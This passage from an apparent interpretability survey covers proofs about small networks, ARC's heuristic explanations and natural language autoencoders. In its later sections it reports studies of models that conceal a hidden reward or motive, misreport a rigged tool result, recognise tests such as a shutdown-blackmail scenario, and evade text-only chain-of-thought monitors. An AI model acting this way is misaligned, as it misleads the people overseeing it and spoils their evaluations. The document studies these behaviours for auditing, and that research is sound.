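with φ running from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k sets how quickly the waves repeat. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ. In the trained network these values are spread almost evenly, as a good set of rectangles requires, and the output weights contain the 2φ that the formula predicts.

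Bounding the difference between the rectangles and the true area is then a standard mathematical problem. Yip and colleagues could do this in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs. However, they set a low threshold for a meaningful result, requiring only that the error be provably smaller than the average size of the area itself.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to help settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had studied similar networks and proposed different algorithms. The paper's main networks are given any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and have to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both.

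Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both had missed. Groups of neurons use a small set of vectors, and every rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within that set. As a result, the score for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct one. In an idealised network with exactly this structure, the correct answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

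Their verifier builds the idealised network from the explanation and calculates that lead. It then bounds how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the lead is bigger than any possible discrepancy, the real network's answer must be correct. A false explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which weakens the guarantee but can't make it invalid.

The calculation ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any meaningful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This is evidence for the new explanation, although someone might still find a better proof based on an old one. The lower guarantees for the other 55% could mean that those networks work differently or that the proof is too loose.

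### Attempts to automate the proofs

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct one from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof carries an error bound ε through the network:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can multiply the size of a difference between two activations, and tₗ is the new error introduced at that layer. If every K is 3 and every t is 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and then 12.1 after the fifth. The true error may be far smaller, but this proof can't give a tighter bound.

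Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The proof treats one feature as dominant at each neuron and counts the others as error. In a small model that writes simple stories, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The guarantees are still vacuous for the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer.

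Another option is to prove less. Like the certified bounds on SAEs, the guarantees in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cover only a limited neighbourhood around an input, but they work for pretrained transformers. For example, they can establish that the same tokens remain among those a particular head attends to most. The paper's motivating case is a two-head transformer in which the head with the smaller gradient was the one whose attention tracked a repeated token. Pruning that head because of its smaller gradient would have made the model easier to fool.

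### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K study, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's main reason, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that proving an absence of structure is extremely hard. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but most people would still estimate that a tenth of its digits are zeros, because nobody has found a reason to expect anything else.

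A heuristic explanation treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and it gives a best guess instead of a guaranteed minimum. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one. ARC reports that a heuristic version of the cubic Max-of-K proof estimated the model's accuracy much more closely than the proofs did.

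### Counting surprise in bits

ARC grades these explanations with a method called surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total surprise of an explanation is the number of bits needed for the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept it. These two terms roughly correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

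ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on/off inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
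| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the final OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per case. The NOT gates follow a regular pattern across 15 pairs of connections, and describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. Seven more bits record that each AND gate has an OR gate as its counterpart. Together, these facts show that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. The final output is therefore always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

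The last explanation happens to be a proof, but the second and third are not, because they make a constant TRUE less surprising without ruling out FALSE. The method also shows when an explanation isn't worth having. In a two-input version of the circuit, describing the same pattern would take 5 bits, while listing the outputs for all four inputs would take only 4.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

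ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this standard to trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained this accuracy in about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions of the input, and 22 for two near-exact matches between coefficients. Selecting such a network in training plausibly took about as many bits, so ARC considers this one fully understood.

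ARC thinks it also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It had not reached the same understanding of a 432-parameter network, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out approximately what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number seen so far, and used the idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy. But their partial understanding didn't let them estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as they could by testing it on random inputs. Many published circuits in language models would presumably fail this standard too.

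### What is lost without a proof

When researchers overlook part of a mechanism, a proof's guarantee gets weaker but remains true. A heuristic estimate can be wrong in that case, and it may contain no sign of the error. This is most dangerous when two seemingly unrelated parts of a network work together only in rare circumstances, because those connections are the most important ones for a safety assessment to find.

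ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that an estimator based on assumptions of independence could perform terribly, but argues that whenever such an assumption fails, there should be structure that explains the failure, which researchers could add to the explanation. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, researchers might not find the structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were equally opaque, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch for structure as training adds it.

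An estimator may also have to accept its explanation without checking it, unlike the verifier that Wu and colleagues built. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An explanation can include this fact, but there may be no short proof of it. Avoiding unverified explanations could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters. ARC accepts them because it aims for accuracy on average over training runs, which is a weaker assurance than a guarantee about the particular network someone wants to deploy.

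### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a method that reasons from a network's structure can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. Reasoning from structure should help most with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing it in random tests would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million runs.

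ARC reported that year that it had matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random components, such as estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random constraints. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gave a fuller result for neural networks, with a method that provably beats sampling for a fixed depth and large enough width. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, correlations and higher-order statistics layer by layer, without running the network.

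ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests mechanistic estimation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate, to within 30%, probabilities a hundred times smaller than a comparable number of random tests could detect.

These networks had random weights. ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks, and training can create the unusual higher-order relationships that the method leaves out. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the estimates, notes that the methods also break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

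In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them will be about as easy as training the networks. Even if ARC succeeds, it expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm would read it for us.

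## Free text: how natural language autoencoders describe activations

Anyone can read a free-text explanation, but it comes with no guarantee, unlike a compact proof. The main difficulty is finding out which of its sentences are true.

### Written reasoning and its gaps

The most familiar free-text explanation of a model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A chain of thought can state a plan, a doubt or an intention, and reading it takes no interpretability tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that choices made during development could make the reasoning less revealing.

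A chain of thought is output, like the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation in the model's layers. Šekrst and Geld compare this with findings from psychology in which people's accounts of their behaviour differ from the process that governed it. Models can also leave things out. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

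Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's work happens only in its activations, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it. Lindsey concludes that tools for reading activations have become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops.

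### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest way to get text out of an activation is to insert it into an ordinary language model and ask the model to describe it. This method, called Patchscopes, requires no training but doesn't work very well. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) fine-tunes the model for the task, making it what Barez, Wu and colleagues call an "activation verbaliser" in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

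The training examples for LatentQA are questions whose answers researchers already know. For instance, if a system prompt tells an assistant to act like a pirate, the researchers know how to answer a question about its tone. They record activations from the assistant's conversation, then train a second model to answer the question from those activations.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended this to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question as input and replies in English. Its training data combined questions about system prompts, yes/no questions about texts ("Is this sentiment positive?") and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples for the prediction task, because the text itself contains the answer.

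The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to explain, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The second term has the direction of v but the length of h, which gives activations from different sources a suitable size. This scaling also removes v's original length, so the oracle can't use it.

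Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from a model that withholds information.

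A common worry is that these tools may just recover the input text and then guess. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Untrained models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, while trained oracles answered about 14% correctly on open-weight models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so their wrong answers can sound as confident as their correct ones.

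Relying on questions causes further problems. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because this is plausible, whatever the activation contains. Someone also has to think of asking about Russian in the first place. Training has a similar limit, since researchers can write examples only when they know the correct answer, and nobody knows the correct answer for what a model is planning.

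### How an NLA learns to write

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by turning an activation into text and trying to recover the activation from the text alone, so it needs no questions or answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, each on activations from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector and includes one special token. The activation h, rescaled, replaces that token's usual input vector. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, four or five short passages long. The reconstructor is a second copy of the target model that stops at the layer where h came from. It takes z as input, and a learned linear map (plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

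Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

For example, suppose the only activations are (1,0) and (0,1), and they are equally common. Their mean is (0.5,0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructions are (0.7,0.3) and (0.3,0.7), the squared error is 0.18 for each, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

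A plain copy of the target model makes a poor verbalizer because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last remaining token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each shortened text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

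Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer by rewarding its better explanations. The reconstructor turns each explanation into an activation, and the smaller the error in that activation, the higher the reward. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations, with the true activations as its targets. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount, and it eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8.

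### No reward for truth

The loss does not reward an explanation for being true. Suppose a model's activation is (1,0) when a text is about rising prices and (0,1) when it is about falling prices. A verbalizer could write "prices are falling" for the first and "prices are rising" for the second. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to turn "falling" into (1,0) and "rising" into (0,1). The FVE would be 1 even though every explanation was false.

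The warm start makes such a neat reversal unlikely, because both halves of the NLA begin with the ordinary meanings of words. But it first trains the verbalizer on one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, and its prompt told it to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and must introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

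The two halves could also develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers looked for subtler codes by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on meaning rather than exact wording. This is good evidence against a code, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true.

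Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation identifies an activation, not that it describes it correctly. A host who points out "the woman with the gin and tonic" may direct a guest to the right person even if her glass holds water. Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, reached much the same view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and that Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's verbalizer did.

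There is some evidence that NLA explanations become more informative with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could predict what the activation should contain, and scores improved on all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classifying texts for Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for tracking training progress than for showing that NLAs find something other methods can't.

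### Checking the findings with other methods

Because training doesn't ensure that the explanations are accurate, the case for NLAs rests on findings that researchers could confirm in some other way. One finding concerns a bug that made early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations of one such conversation described the user as a native Russian speaker, although the prompt gave little reason to think so. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

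This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the data existed independently of the NLA and the search could have found nothing, the explanations had very probably pointed towards the real cause. The discovery is weaker evidence for their exact wording, because the verbalizer might also have mentioned Russian if the activation represented only the language of the coming reply and nothing about the user.

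In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations at successive tokens suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer in place of the tool's. The researchers then checked this with attribution graphs. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own early answer than to the tool's result.

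The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs support the claim about the early answer, but they don't show whether "deception" is the right word.

An NLA also makes a causal test possible, because the reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into a new activation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". NLA explanations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction Δ, which they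 added to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. Using the difference cancels errors common to both reconstructions. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

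The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely, as some of the task vectors in earlier steering experiments seemed to do. The test with the reward for even numbers avoids this problem. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, which did not tell the model to give an odd number. Steering with the difference still made odd answers more common, and was more effective than steering with a random vector.

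Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but question the word "belief". A vector that encodes "even numbers are penalised" might act like an extra line in the prompt, so the model could respond the same way whether the original activation held a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. Small changes to the prompt also alter how often Opus answers with an even number, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

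### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers something it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA explanations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

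To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a response as aware if a grading model found a sign of awareness in any of its 50 explanations. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time.

Counting any hit among 50 makes false alarms more likely. If each explanation had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of responses would count as aware by accident. The rates are therefore informative only in comparison with something else. The researchers made three comparisons, each with a prediction that could have failed:

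| Comparison | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tests against real use | More awareness on tests | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests; 4% of Claude Code sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rises or falls | It moved as predicted on all six tests |
| Original prompts against more realistic versions | Less awareness with realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, but several differences were within the noise |

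On seven of the ten tests with rates above 5%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, gives individual rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark; 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding; and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The 4% in the table comes from two of 50 coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

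These results show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use, but Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. If the activations merely represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, the measured rate would still have changed as it did in all three comparisons. For example, the realistic rewrites turned a formal multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab, which changes both the format and the likelihood that the prompt is a test. The steering result has a further weakness, because the steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The verbalizer may only have been reproducing what the researchers had put in.

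The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

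Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be easier, but the model could then combine clues that it had not combined while writing its response, and it might not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation from the original run, so it can presumably draw fewer new conclusions.

### An auditing game

NLAs have also been useful in a test where the right answer is known. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive of exploiting the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An AI agent with various tools had to find the cause of the odd behaviour.

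Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The comparison with SAEs was fairly even because both tools were trained on the same kind of generic text, at the same layer. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA's explanations sometimes described a quirk as an example of known reward-model biases.

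The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. It might have mentioned reward-model bias because of that knowledge rather than anything in the activation. An auditor may not care where a useful clue comes from, but the source matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation represents. There is some evidence that the activation played a part. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and earlier researchers had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers.

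The advantage also depended on the agent's other tools. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA provided no benefit. NLAs mainly helped agents connect the quirks to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

### Costs and recommended use

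NLAs take a lot of compute to train. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, reinforcement learning took about 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. By comparison, training an activation oracle for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 90 GPU-hours, though on a newer type of chip. Using an NLA is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, so auditors have to choose which parts to read and may choose the wrong ones.

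Free text is also limited in what it can express about a model. A verbalizer receives one activation from one layer, so it can't observe how the model combines information across layers or which algorithm it uses. In the case of the rigged tool, the researchers pieced together the story about the early answer from explanations at many tokens. Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

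Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing them with other methods, which may take more resources. They found that explanations often contain made-up details, so they look for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens. Using NLAs this way suits the early stages of an investigation, when an auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. In the language-switching case, Russian appeared in the explanations before the researchers had thought to ask about it, and they could then search the training data to confirm or refute the suspicion.

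## Checking free-text explanations claim by claim

A theme that recurs across many explanations can start an investigation, but an auditor who wants to cite a single sentence as evidence needs to know whether it is true. NLA explanations mix claims about the input, such as "the text concerns Korean history", with claims about the model, such as "the model suspects a test". The input is enough to check the first kind of claim but not the second. Nearly all the measurements so far concern claims about the input, which are easier to check.

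### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and judge them against the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of specific details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

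Claims that appeared at several of a text's last ten tokens were true more often than claims that appeared at only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

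The NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as confabulated if the source text contradicts it or does not support it. By this standard, 76% to 93% of the claims from four released NLAs were confabulated. Some of these claims may still be correct about the model. For example, an NLA's claim that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would also count as confabulated, because nothing in the text so far supported it.

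The explanations were still informative. A judge model that saw only an explanation answered questions about the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, and picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 97% of the time. But an informative explanation can also contain false claims. In one case, the source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave three invented names.

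In two studies, training did not lower the rate of false claims, even though true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference.

### Planting opinions in the warm start

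The warm start is one possible source of false claims, because the verbalizer begins by imitating summaries that are another model's guesses. To find out how much of the guesses survives reinforcement learning, researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary they used to train an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer learned to end its explanations with that sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of that stage. In a subtler version, the researchers expressed a love of Carthage through the wording of the summaries. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200.

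This is reassuring about opinions unrelated to the text, because explanations have a limited length and words that are the same for every activation don't help to reconstruct any of them. But false statements that vary with the text can still help. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a companion experiment in which the summaries made deliberately false claims about each text. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start, although a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Even with the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

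The deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the good reconstruction. The model was also small and had little training data. Still, the experiment shows that explanations can have a high FVE even when they are almost entirely false.

### Altering one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by altering one claim at a time. If r(z) is the reconstruction score of an explanation z, and z′ is the same explanation with one claim changed to a false or different alternative, then the claim's grounding is

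Δr = r(z) − r(z′)

An explanation paired with the wrong activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. A claim is grounded if Δr is above a chosen threshold.

Each edit must change only the intended claim. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The audit used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

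The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2% with the lowest threshold and 1.6% with the highest). Paraphrasing the explanations reduced the score only to 0.75, while masking all their content words reduced it to 0.04. So the score depends on the content words together, though hardly any single claim affects it. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since changing one of five phrases that all point to Korean history leaves four that still do.

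An ungrounded claim may still be true, and the activation may still contain the information. Dingeto treats the 2% of claims found to be grounded as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In one control, Dingeto added candidate topics to the explanations and ranked them by reconstruction. This method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at a similar rate, the true share would still be below 10%, though small details may be even harder to detect than topics.

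Many details also seem to be missing from the activation, at least in a form a linear probe can recover. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. A verbalizer can't get a name from an activation that doesn't contain it, but its training doesn't teach it to leave the name out.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the score they were training for, but the verbalizer had only merged and repackaged its sentences, and the independent audit found no improvement.

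### False words that carry information

A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto showed this with a small transformer trained on stories that followed a fixed template. Each story named a character, a place and an object, then an activity and something the character found. Dingeto recorded the activation between the two parts, so it could contain only the first three facts.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94, with these claims:

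| Claim in the explanation | What the story contains | Drop in score when altered |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | bead | 0.00 |

The only true claim barely affects the reconstruction, while three false ones affect it strongly. "Paint" has the largest effect, although the model had not yet read about any activity. The word had evidently come to carry some other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor. Dingeto calls this a private code. The hypothetical verbalizer that wrote "falling" for rising prices had the same problem, but here it arose through ordinary training, in all five runs.

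Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by swapping in a second reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's explanations. For the types of claim that carried codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not just due to the second reconstructor being weaker. The method needs no access to the verbalizer's weights, but identifying a code requires knowing which claims are false, which was easy in the template stories and is much harder for claims about a model's beliefs.

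It is less clear whether NLAs for real language models use private codes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that having an outside model reword the explanations typically moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way towards that of an unrelated explanation, while shuffling the words moved it 15% of the way. These results, like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing tests, count against a code based on unusual wording. But such tests wouldn't detect a code like Mia's, because a faithful paraphrase of "she is at the market" still places her at a market.

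Swapping reconstructors is a better test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor was given explanations written for another model. The resulting loss was equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the information was therefore in ordinary English that a different reconstructor could use. Private codes might explain some of the loss, but so might differences between the two models.

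### Picking the right activation and the wrong description

An auditor usually wants to know which of two explanations of an activation is true, but NLA training scores each explanation against a single activation and never compares it with a rival explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the consequences of this, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations.

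The reconstructor served as the auditor. It turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the explanation whose activation was closer to the true one won. Training with the verbalizer and comparing against the true activation gave it two advantages over a human auditor. The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Given an explanation and 40 activations, the reconstructor also picked the right activation 95% of the time.

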